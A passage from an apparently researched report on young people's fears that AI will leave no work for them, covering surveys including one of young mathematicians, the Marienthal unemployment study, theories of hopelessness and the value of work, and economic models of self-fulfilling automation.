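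It isn't clear what they were angry about. Eight in ten thought that using AI tools to finish tasks faster was likely to make learning harder in future, and 42% expected AI to harm their critical thinking. Work was part of it, as 48% of those with jobs thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37%. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core* reports that, in the same data, those aged 22 and over were more anxious than those aged 14 to 21, as one would expect if the worry were about jobs. However, the younger group also used AI more. Young people do not seem to have given up, since 56% of school pupils believed they would know how to use AI in their daily lives after leaving school, 12 points more than the year before.

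The British evidence comes closest to capturing the belief that there is "no job for me". *Britain's broken social contract* (2026), from the think tank IPPR, analysed answers that 16- to 21-year-olds gave between 2010 and 2025 to Understanding Society, a large household survey. Respondents estimated the percentage chance that they would be successful and that they would become unemployed for a long time. In 2010–12, 55% rated their chance of success at 80% or more, but by 2023–25 fewer than 40% did. The share who rated it at 20% or less rose from under 2% in 2015–17 to 6%. The share who saw at least an 80% chance of long-term unemployment roughly tripled, to 7%.

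The gap between 7% and Pew's 73% shows that expecting fewer jobs can be very different from expecting to have no job oneself, although the countries, ages and questions differ. None of these questions was about whether young people expected to be of no use.

### Housing, work and mental health

IPPR dates the turning point in British confidence to 2015–17, at least five years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI did not start the fall. It points to public spending cuts, personalised algorithms and worsening mental health at that time, and to expensive housing and insecure work since. In FE News' *Britain's Young People are Losing Faith in their Future*, IPPR's Jamie O'Halloran mentions AI as one upheaval alongside wars and record temperatures.

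Mental health makes the answers harder to interpret. Only 24% of young people with poor mental health were confident of success, compared with 48% of the rest. IPPR thinks the influence almost certainly runs both ways, since depression can make people pessimistic about the future and a bleak future can make them depressed. Wonkhe's *Young people are pessimistic about their future. Should they be?* notes that the pessimism appears at every level of deprivation, and that it is not obviously irrational when over a million people aged 16 to 24 are out of work, education and training.

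Fear of AI may partly result from insecurity. A European Commission survey, described in The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026), found that fear of displacement was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers. If people were only judging their own exposure to generative AI, we would expect educated workers to be more afraid. People whose position is already weak may find it easier to believe that a machine will replace them.

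These other causes explain the British figures better than the American ones. High rents are not a direct reason to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, though a long and fruitless job search might make that forecast easier to believe. IPPR's *I feel quite unsettled* (2026) finds that young people in England are "still dreaming as big as ever" but are less confident of success, support or a second chance.

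### Young mathematicians in autumn 2026

Mathematicians are the closest current example of people whose central skill a machine has overtaken. In May 2026, an AI disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points, and by September an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brandenberger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from 17 September to 8 October. About 85% were graduate students. Respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States but also in Canada, India and Europe.

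In the survey, 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics "over the last couple of months". The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports from the survey's charts that 9% had become more likely to stay, 76% expected AI to make a permanent post harder to get, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. According to Aaj Tak's Hindi report *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, 59% worried about whether mathematics would still be an interesting and meaningful career in ten years. That worry is closer to "no use for people" than anything Pew, Gallup or IPPR asked about.

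Housing can't have changed enough in two months to produce these answers, so AI is very probably the main cause. It is still uncertain how common the feeling is. Brandenberger et al. asked colleagues elsewhere to circulate the form, which then spread by word of mouth and through conference chat groups. People upset about AI had more reason to fill it in, and nobody knows how many ignored it. The three organisers say that their own views may have affected the questions and the choice of groups, and that the survey is an informal temperature check rather than rigorous science. A reported fall in probability could also be a drop from 90% to 85% or from 90% to 10%.

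People who leave academic mathematics may still be planning a future. One respondent was thinking of moving into AI safety, and another of studying something more applied. But some comments went beyond careers. One person found it hard to do research or attend seminars when "none of the individual work will matter much".

Senior mathematicians have argued that mathematicians will still be needed even if machines can prove theorems. In an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, 25 of them wrote that solving problems was only a means to understanding, and that ideas from AI would never become fully alive without people to develop them. Several younger respondents were unconvinced. One could not imagine anyone funding mathematicians to explain AI's proofs on a large scale, and suspected that the people proposing this already had tenure. The two sides could both be right, since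 the letter is about the purpose of mathematics rather than its funding.

Another respondent did not see why AI's superiority should drive anyone out of mathematics. This person argued that if mathematics is beautiful, it is no less beautiful because a machine is better at it. That view is perhaps easier to maintain for someone who, like this respondent, never expected a job devoted purely to understanding mathematics.

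### Ahead of the facts or behind them

Mathematicians have mostly underestimated what machines can do. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, as believing that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with over 20 mathematicians at a congress in July, many of whom were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that in October the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in about 2050. A mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved it the following month. Even in the survey, one respondent called AI "deeply incompetent at original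 research".

Mathematicians' beliefs about their job prospects may go beyond the evidence. A proof produced by AI shows what the technology can do, but universities and funders will decide how many mathematicians to employ. One respondent thought it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because keeping up with its results would take more people.

For workers in general, the belief that "there is no job for me" goes well beyond the employment figures, which show trouble mainly for the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI. Most Americans told Pew they expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and it is too early to say whether that expectation is exaggerated. Some people have not yet decided what to expect for themselves. One of the young mathematicians was waiting to see whether the profession would find a way for people to work alongside AI, and planned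 to leave if it didn't.

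## What losing a role does to a person's sense of the future

Researchers have only begun to follow people who think a machine has made them redundant, but they have spent over ninety years studying people who lost their work for other reasons. The best-known study took place in an Austrian factory village during the Depression.

### A village without work

Marienthal, about twenty miles from Vienna, depended on a textile factory that closed in 1929. When a team of psychologists arrived at the end of 1931, only one family in five had a member with regular work. Most of the others lived on unemployment relief, and incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages. The team's study, *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), combined statistics with close observation of daily life. The researchers kept a file on each of the 478 families and got to know people by handing out clothes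 and running medical consultations and courses.

The villagers had far more time to read, but they read less. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for loans and added more books. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60%, even though unemployed readers paid only four groschen a copy. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27% of its subscribers, so people were not simply saving money. Membership of the Social Democratic Party fell by a third, while its cremation society, which spared families a sudden funeral bill, grew by 19%.

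Time came to matter less, at least to the men. The researchers hid at a window and timed people walking down the main street. Of 33 men who covered a reasonable distance without stopping, 18 walked at about two miles an hour and only seven at three. Of 17 women, ten walked at three. In a separate count, 39 of 68 men stopped at least three times, compared with three of 32 women. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. On an hourly record of his day, one man wrote, for part of the morning, "in the meantime midday comes around". The women had homes to run on very little money, and Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. Many still wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the wages.

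The team also asked 57 adults about their plans. Only 15 had any, mostly to leave the village, and just one of them had done anything about it. When the researchers offered a pair of trousers as a prize for the best essay on "How I see my future", only 15 young people entered. The five apprentices among them described particular next steps in their trades. The others wrote about a better future in general, such as the coming of socialism, but not about their own. The apprentices lived in the same depressed village but had a trade to plan around, though young people with plans may also have been better at getting apprenticeships.

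Jahoda and colleagues sorted families into groups by their attitude, and estimated how common each was:

- Unbroken (23%): they kept up their homes, made plans and went on looking for work.
- Resigned (70%): they looked after their homes and children and were fairly calm, but had no plans or hopes.
- Broken (7%): they were either in despair or so apathetic that they neglected their homes and children.

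These percentages are rough estimates. The team classified only 100 families, chosen because they needed help most, and judged that these included every broken family in the village. It then assumed that the ratio of unbroken to resigned families was about the same in the rest of the village.

The resigned families come closest to the redundancy scenario. They had largely given up on the future but were not especially miserable, so a mood questionnaire might have shown little wrong with them.

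Poverty may have caused much of this. Monthly income per person, adjusted for household size and make-up, averaged 34 schillings in unbroken families, 30 in resigned ones, 25 in those in despair and 19 in apathetic ones. Sixty people, 47 of them under forty, had also emigrated, and they were probably among the most energetic villagers. Nobody had timed the villagers' walking before the factory closed. Lazarsfeld later admitted that the team had devised its categories by intuition, and his discomfort with the methods led him to refuse an English translation for years. Some activities also picked up once the first shock had passed. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930.

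### What a job gives besides pay

Jahoda went back to Marienthal in late 1933 and concluded that only work could counter the resignation, an idea that a recent job guarantee has tested in the same municipality. Decades later she developed a theory of why work matters so much. People take jobs to earn a living, but a job also has latent benefits, which are things it provides without anyone intending it to:

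- Timetable: it divides up the day and the week.
- Company: it brings people into regular contact with others outside their family.
- Shared purpose: it makes them part of something larger than themselves.
- Status: it earns them recognition.
- Activity: it gives them a reason to get up and do something.

Jahoda thought that everyone needs these things and that hobbies or voluntary work rarely supply enough of them. According to *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, she argued that unemployed people do not enjoy their free time and feel they are on the scrap heap.

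*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies to test the theory. Unemployed people reported less of all five benefits than employed people. The gap was widest for status, at 0.94 standard deviations, and narrowest for social contact, at 0.39. Together, the five benefits and people's financial situation accounted for 19% of the differences in mental health. Financial situation was the strongest predictor, followed by shared purpose and a daily timetable. These are correlations, so depression may also make people see their lives as emptier and less useful.

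The psychologist David Fryer disagreed with Jahoda. He argued that unemployment does harm mainly through lack of money, because people under severe financial strain have less control over their lives and cannot plan ahead. This would explain the lack of planning in Marienthal at least as well as the loss of a timetable does. If Fryer is right, a society that paid people enough to live on would prevent much of the damage, even if it never found them work.

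### Why people stop trying

Psychologists have several other explanations of why people give up, and they differ over what would make someone start again.

One explanation is learned helplessness. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks. Dogs in one group could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, while those in the other could do nothing. The researchers later put the dogs in a box where jumping a low barrier would end the shock. Most dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon jumped, but most of the others did not. Applied to people, the theory is that someone whose actions have no effect comes to believe that acting makes no difference, even in situations where it would help. One man in Marienthal sent 130 job applications in his first year out of work and received no replies. By the time the Marienthal researchers met him,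 he had stopped applying and was spending half the day in bed.

Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale revised the theory of learned helplessness in 1978 to include how people explain their failures. People lose self-respect when they think others could succeed where they fail. If they think nobody could succeed, they may become just as passive without thinking less of themselves. Passivity also lasts longer and spreads further when people think the cause is permanent and affects everything they do. Someone who believes that machines will always beat everyone at everything attributes failure to a cause that is permanent and general but not personal.

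Hopelessness theory, which Abramson and others proposed in 1989, holds that hopelessness is a sufficient cause of one kind of depression. A hopeless person expects that what they want won't happen, or that what they dread will, and that they can do nothing about it. The theory may fit the redundancy scenario better than the experiment with dogs does, because a teenager could come to expect this about work without ever having failed at a job.

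According to expectancy-value theory, people put effort into something based on how likely they think they are to succeed and how much they value success, weighed against the cost. Suppose a course costs £10,000 and leads to a job worth an extra £50,000 over someone's career. If they think they have a 60% chance of getting the job, the expected gain is £30,000 and the course is worth taking. If a forecast about AI lowers their estimate to 10%, the expected gain falls to £5,000, which is less than the course costs. A false forecast could therefore start the redundancy loop even among people who are making sensible decisions.

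If prospects improve, people who had merely judged that trying was not worthwhile should start again once they hear the news. Helpless people may not believe the news, or may believe it and still not try. The man with the 130 applications could belong to either group, since he had also begun to worry about the cost of postage. The unused library is harder to explain as a calculation, because the books were free and no less interesting than before. But people who are hungry and worried may also find it hard to read.

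The sociologists Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough introduced the term "mattering" in 1981 for people's feeling that others notice them, care what happens to them and depend on them. Being depended on gives a person a reason to plan, because somebody will need them to be there. If this is what protects people's sense of the future, those who lose their jobs but have children to look after should keep more of it than those who live alone. The women of Marienthal, whose families depended on them all day, did keep their sense of time. But they were also busier than the men, which could explain the difference, and the figures for adults with plans do not separate women from men.

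### Job loss and health

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, concludes that unemployment damages mental health and life satisfaction. The harm goes beyond the loss of income and grows the longer a person is out of work. The review bases its conclusion on factory closures and on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Comparing people with and without jobs can't establish that unemployment causes harm, because depressed people may be more likely to lose their jobs. Closures help solve this problem because everyone at the factory loses their job, whatever their state of mind. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, workers who lost their jobs had a 79% higher risk of death that year, and the risk was still 11% higher twenty years later.

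*Happiness, Work, and Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2021) reports that unemployment lowers life satisfaction but leaves day-to-day feelings mostly unaffected. Many people do not enjoy being at work, and those without jobs can spend more of the day on things they like. So someone can have a fairly pleasant day and still think their life is going badly. Neither measure shows whether they are saving or training for anything.

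### Work compared with the same money

The best evidence that work helps people in ways that money does not comes from an experiment in Bangladesh with Rohingya refugees, who had fled Myanmar and could not legally take jobs. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 adults who had not worked in the previous two weeks and randomly assigned them, by camp block, to three groups for eight weeks. Each person in the control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering short surveys, and each person in the cash group received 450 taka a week for doing the same. Each person in the work group earned about 450 taka a week for a part-time job. Three days a week, they walked around their block four times a day and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing. The researchers told them that aid organisations needed this information to improve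 their services.

Work improved a combined index of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash improved it by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. People in the work group were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. When the researchers offered an extra week of work, about 70% were willing to do it without pay. More than half still preferred unpaid work when the alternative was a brief survey that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings.

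Life satisfaction was the only part of the index that cash, like work, clearly improved, so measuring satisfaction alone would have missed much of what work added.

Hussam and colleagues also measured two things closer to future orientation, and work affected only one of them. People given eight weeks of work felt more secure about the long-term future than people given cash. They were no more likely to expect a job later, so better prospects don't seem to explain the difference. But they were no more patient than other participants when choosing between money now and a larger sum later, so the work didn't make them put more weight on the future, at least where money was concerned.

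The researchers then looked for what made the job helpful. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts in advance made no difference, though workers without one also had work to organise their week around. The job hardly increased how much people talked to others. But men ranked their own value to their families higher when they had work and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked theirs higher in both cases.

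This fits the idea of mattering, but the men may simply have felt ashamed of taking a handout because they thought a husband should earn. The job also had a stated purpose, and nobody tested whether people would have felt as valuable doing a task they knew a machine could do for a hundredth of the price.

### Unemployed people who retire

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) used German survey data that follow the same people from 1984 to 2009 to study what happens when unemployed people reach retirement. These people became more satisfied with their lives, even though little changed except their official status: their income and daily routine stayed much the same, and they still had no job. People who retired from a job were, on average, about as satisfied as before.

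When unemployed people retired, their life satisfaction rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, twice the boost that newlyweds get, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). The three economists who studied this write on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, that the increase brought people back to the level of satisfaction they had before they last became unemployed. They argue that unemployed people of working age break the social norm that people who can work should have a job, and that retirement releases them from this norm. The increase was even larger among people who retired for reasons outside their control, and larger for men than for women, as one would expect if men feel more pressure to have a job.

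Retiring also ends job applications and rejections, so the norm may not be the whole explanation. According to the same news report, hope keeps unemployed people unhappy. If that is right, some of these people became more satisfied because they had stopped hoping for a future in work.

### Five groups compared

Chan and colleagues compare unemployed people with four other groups who do not work, or do not need to work in the ordinary way. They found these results:

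| Group | Do they work? | How they fare |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | No, though they want to | Worse health and life satisfaction, but often a normal daily mood |
| Retirees | No, and most chose to stop | Over 90% satisfied in large American surveys |
| Lottery winners | Mostly yes | 85–89% keep working, often with more time off |
| Citizens of Gulf states | Yes, often in well-paid state jobs | Public employees are more satisfied than private ones |
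| Financially dependent spouses | Often not for pay | Well if the arrangement suits them, badly if not |

Lottery winners who keep working show that they would rather work than stop in a society where most adults have a job and expect others to have one. In one American study, the average prize was worth $7.2 million in today's money. These winners are often cited as proof that people want to work, but their choice doesn't show that they would be unhappy in a society where nobody worked.

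Gulf citizens are the group most like people whom the market does not need. In 2001, the government employed more than 60% of working citizens in most Gulf states and about 90% in the United Arab Emirates. A state can evidently give people a job and a respected position when private employers would pay them less. However, these jobs were secure, undemanding and unusually well paid, which would make most people happier. They also left citizens dependent on the state. When people protested subsidy cuts after oil prices fell, governments often responded with more repression.

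Spouses who depend on their partner's income run a similar risk. When couples divorce after fifty, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women gave up paid work to raise children. Someone with no income of their own may be content for decades and still have good reason to worry about the future.

None of this is direct evidence about how people see their future. The studies that Chan and colleagues review mostly measure health, mood, satisfaction or sense of purpose, and nobody seems to have asked the five groups the same questions about their plans.

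### Work, choice or a broken norm

The comparison does help to separate three possible causes of harm: having no work, having no choice about it, and breaking a norm.

Lack of work cannot be enough by itself to make people unhappy. Paul and colleagues found that retirees report about the same shortage of work's latent benefits as unemployed people do. They have much less company and activity than employed people, though only slightly less status. Yet most retirees are satisfied with their lives, and in one long-running study about 70% had little change in wellbeing when they retired. This is some evidence against Jahoda's view that people need all five benefits and can rarely get enough of them without a job. Retirees may also need less of these benefits than a full working week provides, since an hour or two of volunteering seems to help.

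Chan and colleagues emphasize choice more. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to stop working, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to stop, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who had to work but would rather have been at home.

But the Germans who went from unemployment into retirement did not choose to lose their jobs, and those who had no say in when they retired gained the most. A norm that people should work can explain this, but choice can't. Chan and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found unemployment does more harm in countries where this norm is stronger.

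The lack of work and the shame of being unemployed probably both do harm. The Rohingya trial is good evidence that work itself can help people who want it and have little else to do. The German result is good evidence that shame accounts for much of the unhappiness of unemployed people in a rich country. An income would therefore not be enough for people who lost their work to machines if everyone around them still thinks a decent adult has a job.

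### If everyone is out of work

A norm may weaken when hardly anyone can follow it. In a British study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployment did less harm to people whose partner was also out of work, or who lived in a region where many others were, even though new jobs are harder to find in such a region. However, people with jobs can become less happy as unemployment rises around them, perhaps because they fear losing their own. The transition to an economy with few jobs could therefore be worse than its end, because a growing minority would feel ashamed of being out of work while those still employed feared losing their jobs.

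Marienthal is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when nearly everyone loses their work at once, and it partly supports this. At first, women thought only their own husbands couldn't find a job, and kept sending them out to look. Later, when researchers asked men their occupation, 52% wrote "unemployed". Jahoda and colleagues saw no extreme signs of mass neurosis. They suspected that despair would set in at a higher income in places where only some people were out of work, because the unemployed would compare themselves with people who still had jobs.

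Yet most families in this village had no plans. Sharing their misfortune may have spared people some shame, but it gave them nothing to look forward to. Similarly, if work disappeared for everyone, people might report in surveys that each year they felt better about being jobless, even as fewer of them studied or saved.

Marienthal was poor, though, and a society with plenty of machines need not be poor. Contented retirees show that people can live well without a job when they have enough money and nobody blames them for not working. But most of them stopped late in life, after a career that gave them savings, skills and a sense of having done their part. Someone who retired at twenty would have perhaps sixty years to plan for and no career to look back on, and researchers have hardly studied people in that position.

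## How the expectation could make itself true

Suppose each member of a school year group is deciding whether to train for a profession. Training costs $30,000 and pays $80,000 × s, where s is the share of the group that trains, because employers keep human teams only if they can find enough skilled people to fill them. Each person who trains therefore gains 80s − 30 thousand dollars.

The tipping point is where s is 37.5%, because the gain there is zero. If people expect 20% of the group to train, they expect training to bring in 16 and cost 30, a loss of 14, so nobody trains. If they expect 60% to train, they expect a gain of 18, so everyone trains. In both cases they misjudge how many will train, but their choice is still the best one given what everyone else does. Anyone who had trained alone in the first case would have lost the full 30, and the next year group can see that.

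The example has multiple equilibria, meaning that the same talent, costs and technology can lead to either of two stable outcomes. Expectations can determine which one occurs.

AI could make human teams less valuable to employers. If it cuts their value from 80 to 50, the tipping point rises to 60%. A group that expects half its members to train would have trained before but now would not. If AI cuts the value to 25, training loses money even when everyone does it, since 25 − 30 is −5, so pessimism about training is correct whatever people expect others to do.

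### When other people's training raises your pay

A skill often pays less when more people have it, which is the opposite of what the example assumes. If half of all dental students drop out, those who graduate can charge more, and the high pay attracts new students. Believing a forecast that dentistry has no future would then make the forecast false. So the redundancy loop works only if something makes skilled people worth more when there are many of them.

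In *A Microfoundation for Social Increasing Returns in Human Capital Accumulation*, Acemoglu (1996) models a labor market in which people choose their education before they know who will employ them, and firms choose their equipment before they know whom they will hire. Firms that expect skilled applicants buy better equipment. Because searching for a job or a worker is costly, people and firms settle for less than the ideal match, so even workers with no extra training use the better equipment and earn more from the skills they have. Acemoglu shows that such a market can easily have multiple equilibria.

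He had no direct evidence for the mechanism. He cited Rauch's finding that wages are about 3% higher in metropolitan areas where people average an extra year of education, but also Mare's finding that much of this gap disappears after allowing for lasting differences between areas.

When dentists are scarce, their pay rises and more people train to become dentists. AI may also weaken this effect, since a shortage of workers can't push pay above the price of a machine that does the job equally well.

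Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model how this could happen inside a profession. Junior lawyers learn by reviewing contracts. AI can take over that work, but it can also help senior lawyers develop new services, which create more work for juniors to learn from. Where people can learn a great deal on the job, stable outcomes come in pairs. In the better outcome of each pair, juniors do enough work to become skilled managers, who then create more junior work. In the worse one, firms automate most or all of the junior work and few people learn. Cheaper AI improves the better outcome and pushes the worse one towards no learning at all, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap".

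Firms make about the same profit in both outcomes, so they have little reason to care which occurs. Junior pay is also a misleading guide, because when some junior work remains in the worse outcome, it pays more than it does in the better one.

### The Reverse Big Push

Firms can face the same kind of choice as the students. In the "big push" theory of industrialisation, factories that open together give one another customers, because their workers spend their wages on the other factories' goods. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes the opposite process, in which firms that replace their staff take away one another's customers.

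A design studio in a city can use AI in two ways. It can keep its whole team and give them AI tools, or it can replace a share d of the team and rent AI as orders come in. If the full team has ℓ people on a wage of w, and the local market has size M, its profits are:

- With a full team: b_H × M − w × ℓ
- Automated: b_A × M − w × (1 − d) × ℓ

Here b_H and b_A are what the studio earns per dollar of market size, after paying for AI and anything else that varies with orders. The model assumes that b_H is larger, because people can tailor and check the work. The difference between them is κ, so a full team earns an extra κM and costs an extra dwℓ. The studio keeps the team if κM is larger than dwℓ, which is more likely in a big market because the payroll, unlike the bill for AI, doesn't shrink when orders fall.

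The size of the market depends partly on payrolls, because workers spend a share μ of their wages on local services. The rest of the demand comes from elsewhere. A studio that dismisses designers loses little revenue from their reduced spending, because designers spend most of their money at other businesses.

If wages are fixed, two thresholds describe what happens. Let q be the size of the market, relative to the payroll of a full team, when every firm keeps its team. Then d₁ = κq/(1 + κμ) and d₂ = κq. With illustrative values of κ = 0.3, μ = 0.5 and q = 2, d₁ is 0.6/1.15, or about 52%, and d₂ is 60%. This gives three regions:

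- AI replaces less than 52% of a team: every firm keeps its team, whatever the others do.
- AI replaces between 52% and 60%: either all firms keep their teams or all automate, and both outcomes are stable.
- AI replaces more than 60%: every firm automates, whatever the others do.

Suppose a full team costs $100,000 a year and AI could replace 55% of it. If the other firms keep their teams, the market is worth $200,000 per firm. A full team earns $60,000 more than an automated one and costs $55,000 more, so the firm keeps it. If the other firms have automated, each has cut $55,000 of wages, half of which people used to spend locally, so the market shrinks to $172,500 per firm. A full team now earns only $51,750 more, so the firm automates too. Keeping a full team is worthwhile only if more than about 39% of firms keep theirs.

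### What firms expect of one another

So far each firm has looked only at current profits. If more than 39% of firms have full teams, the rest rebuild theirs, and if fewer do, the rest automate. Banerjee and Wang point out that this is not yet a self-fulfilling belief, since the initial share of firms with full teams determines the outcome.

When firms look ahead, as they do in the fuller model, their expectations can determine whether a city automates or keeps its teams. Each firm gets a chance to reorganise only now and then, so it has to guess how big the market will be while it is locked in. Suppose 70% of firms still have full teams, chances come about once a year, switching is free, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. Keeping a team currently earns a firm about $2,500 a year more than automating. But if the firm expects all the others to automate when they can, it also expects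 to be stuck with a payroll in a shrinking market. The later losses slightly outweigh the present gain, so it automates, and the others do too for the same reason. If they all expect teams to survive, they keep them.

However, this kind of slide is fragile. If firms in this example had to pay a one-off $10,000 for severance and new systems in order to automate, they would not join it.

Chance may also reduce the role of beliefs. Banerjee and Wang add a public source of uncertainty, such as the quality of AI, that drifts at random and sometimes makes one choice clearly better. Under certain technical conditions, each sequence of shocks then allows only one path. If firms can also reorganise very often, they make the "risk-dominant" choice, which here means the better choice for a firm that expects half of the others to automate. With the values above, that choice changes when AI can replace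 about 56% of a team. At 55%, firms keep their teams. At 57%, the tipping point has risen to 65% of firms, and they automate, although they could all still have kept their teams profitably. A small improvement in AI would therefore make firms automate even if they were optimistic.

### How much the model supports

My values for κ, μ and q are illustrative, and my κ is higher than any Banerjee and Wang use. In their central case, they take q = 2.61 from the receipts and payrolls of American professional services, with μ = 0.61 and κ = 0.15. Both outcomes are then possible only when AI replaces between about 36% and 39% of a team. If wages fall as firms automate, rebuilding a team becomes cheaper, and this range can narrow from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2.

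If the share of a team that AI could replace rose by ten points a year, it would cross the wider of these ranges in about four months. After that, firms would automate regardless of what they believed. On these numbers, expectations would mostly affect when firms automated, unless the share stopped rising inside the range.

Nobody has measured κ directly, and it may be zero or negative in some cases. In the computer-game experiment described earlier, buyers offered more for games the AI had designed alone. The feedback through local spending also weakens if dismissed workers soon find other jobs nearby.

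Where both outcomes are possible, the local economy does better when firms keep full teams, and in the fixed-wage version every firm's owners also earn more. Banerjee and Wang recommend a payment to firms that keep their teams, or an equivalent tax on automation, to account for the benefits to customers and other businesses that each firm ignores. If firms have already automated, getting them to rebuild their teams may require a temporary extra payment.

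In the example where AI replaces 55% of a team, slightly more than $3,250 a year per firm would be enough if the government wanted only to get firms back to full teams. If firms were optimistic, it could stop paying once 39% of them had rebuilt. To rule out another slide caused by pessimism, it would have to keep paying until about 77% had rebuilt.

### Automating whatever others do

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) also describes firms reducing one another's sales by automating, but its model doesn't involve a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose seven firms share a market, and a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $30 when AI does. Automating the task saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in this market, so sales fall by $35. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automated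 loses only $5.

Each further task is also harder to automate. If the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from $0 for the first task to $100 for the last, each firm stops when it has automated 65% of its tasks. If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their joint profits, they would stop at 35%, and both owners and workers would be better off.

A firm that was certain its rivals would hold back would still automate 65% of its tasks, because their choices don't change what it gains from automating one more. Even with perfect foresight of the damage, each firm does best by adding to it.

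The two models differ because a smaller market affects firms with human teams differently in each. In *The Reverse Big Push*, a firm earns more from each extra dollar of demand when people do the work than when AI does, so losing customers hurts firms with full human teams most. In the basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap*, a task produces the same output whether a person or AI does it, so a fall in demand hurts both kinds of firm equally and gives neither a reason to switch.

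The remedies differ too. Reassuring firms about one another might help in the first case but would not help in the second. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on each automated task, $30 in this example, fully corrects the problem. Retraining and profit sharing help somewhat. A universal basic income supports people but doesn't change firms' incentive to automate.

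### Low expectations of other people

Long before generative AI, economists studied how expecting people to invest little in their skills can lead them to do so. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) imagine two groups of workers with equal ability. Employers can see which group a worker belongs to but not whether the worker has the skills for a better job, so they rely on an imperfect test. If they think fewer people in one group are qualified, they demand a higher score from that group.

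Suppose the better job is worth $10,000 to a worker. With an ordinary pass mark, 90% of trained people and 50% of untrained people pass, so training raises a person's chance of passing by 40 percentage points and is worth $4,000. With a high pass mark, 30% and 10% pass, so training is worth only $2,000. Someone whose training would cost $3,000 will train only if the pass mark is ordinary. Employers who set a high mark for a group therefore find fewer qualified people in it, just as they expected. No single employer can fix this, because people choose whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

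The same could happen to a generation if employers assumed that young people had let AI do their learning. AI might also make tests less informative. If untrained applicants can use AI to produce work as good as that of trained ones, training adds little to anyone's chances of being hired, even if employers would value the skill. This worried the young mathematician who wondered how a hiring committee would recognise a clever newcomer.

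Forcing employers to promote both groups at the same rate can end the stereotype or preserve it. Employers who still expect little of one group may lower its pass mark so far that nearly everyone passes, trained or not, which again makes training pointless. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv tested temporary hiring subsidies in small experimental job markets (*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, 2021). The subsidies almost eliminated discrimination while they were in place, but few of the benefits lasted after the subsidies ended. This is a reason to doubt that a temporary payment for keeping human teams would have a permanent effect.

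### Low expectations of oneself

One person alone can get caught in a similar loop. *Poverty and Aspirations Failure* (Dalton, Ghosal and Mani, 2016) models people who know that a higher goal makes them try harder, but overlook that trying harder would also raise their goals. Rich and poor people make the same mistake, but it harms the poor more. Suppose effort doubles whatever wealth a person starts with. A poor person gains less from it than a rich one, so they try less, achieve less and lower their goal to match, which gives them another reason not to try.

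Below a certain level of wealth, effort isn't worthwhile and only money helps. Above a higher level, people always make the effort. In between, someone can settle into either high goals with high effort or low goals with low effort. In part of that range, under some assumptions about how people value beating their goals, raising a person's goals is enough to make them better off.

Dalton and colleagues conclude that low aspirations are a consequence of poverty rather than its original cause. They mention a programme in West Bengal that offered assets and training to very poor households. Despite the programme's benefits, 35.6% of the households turned it down. Low aspirations could explain this, though some households reportedly refused because of rumours or a lack of time.

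Judging by the model, encouragement might help some people facing competition from AI. A student with some savings and a marketable skill may only need persuading to aim higher. But someone whose work now sells for almost nothing is more like the poorest people in the model, for whom encouragement would change nothing.

### Do employers act on forecasts?

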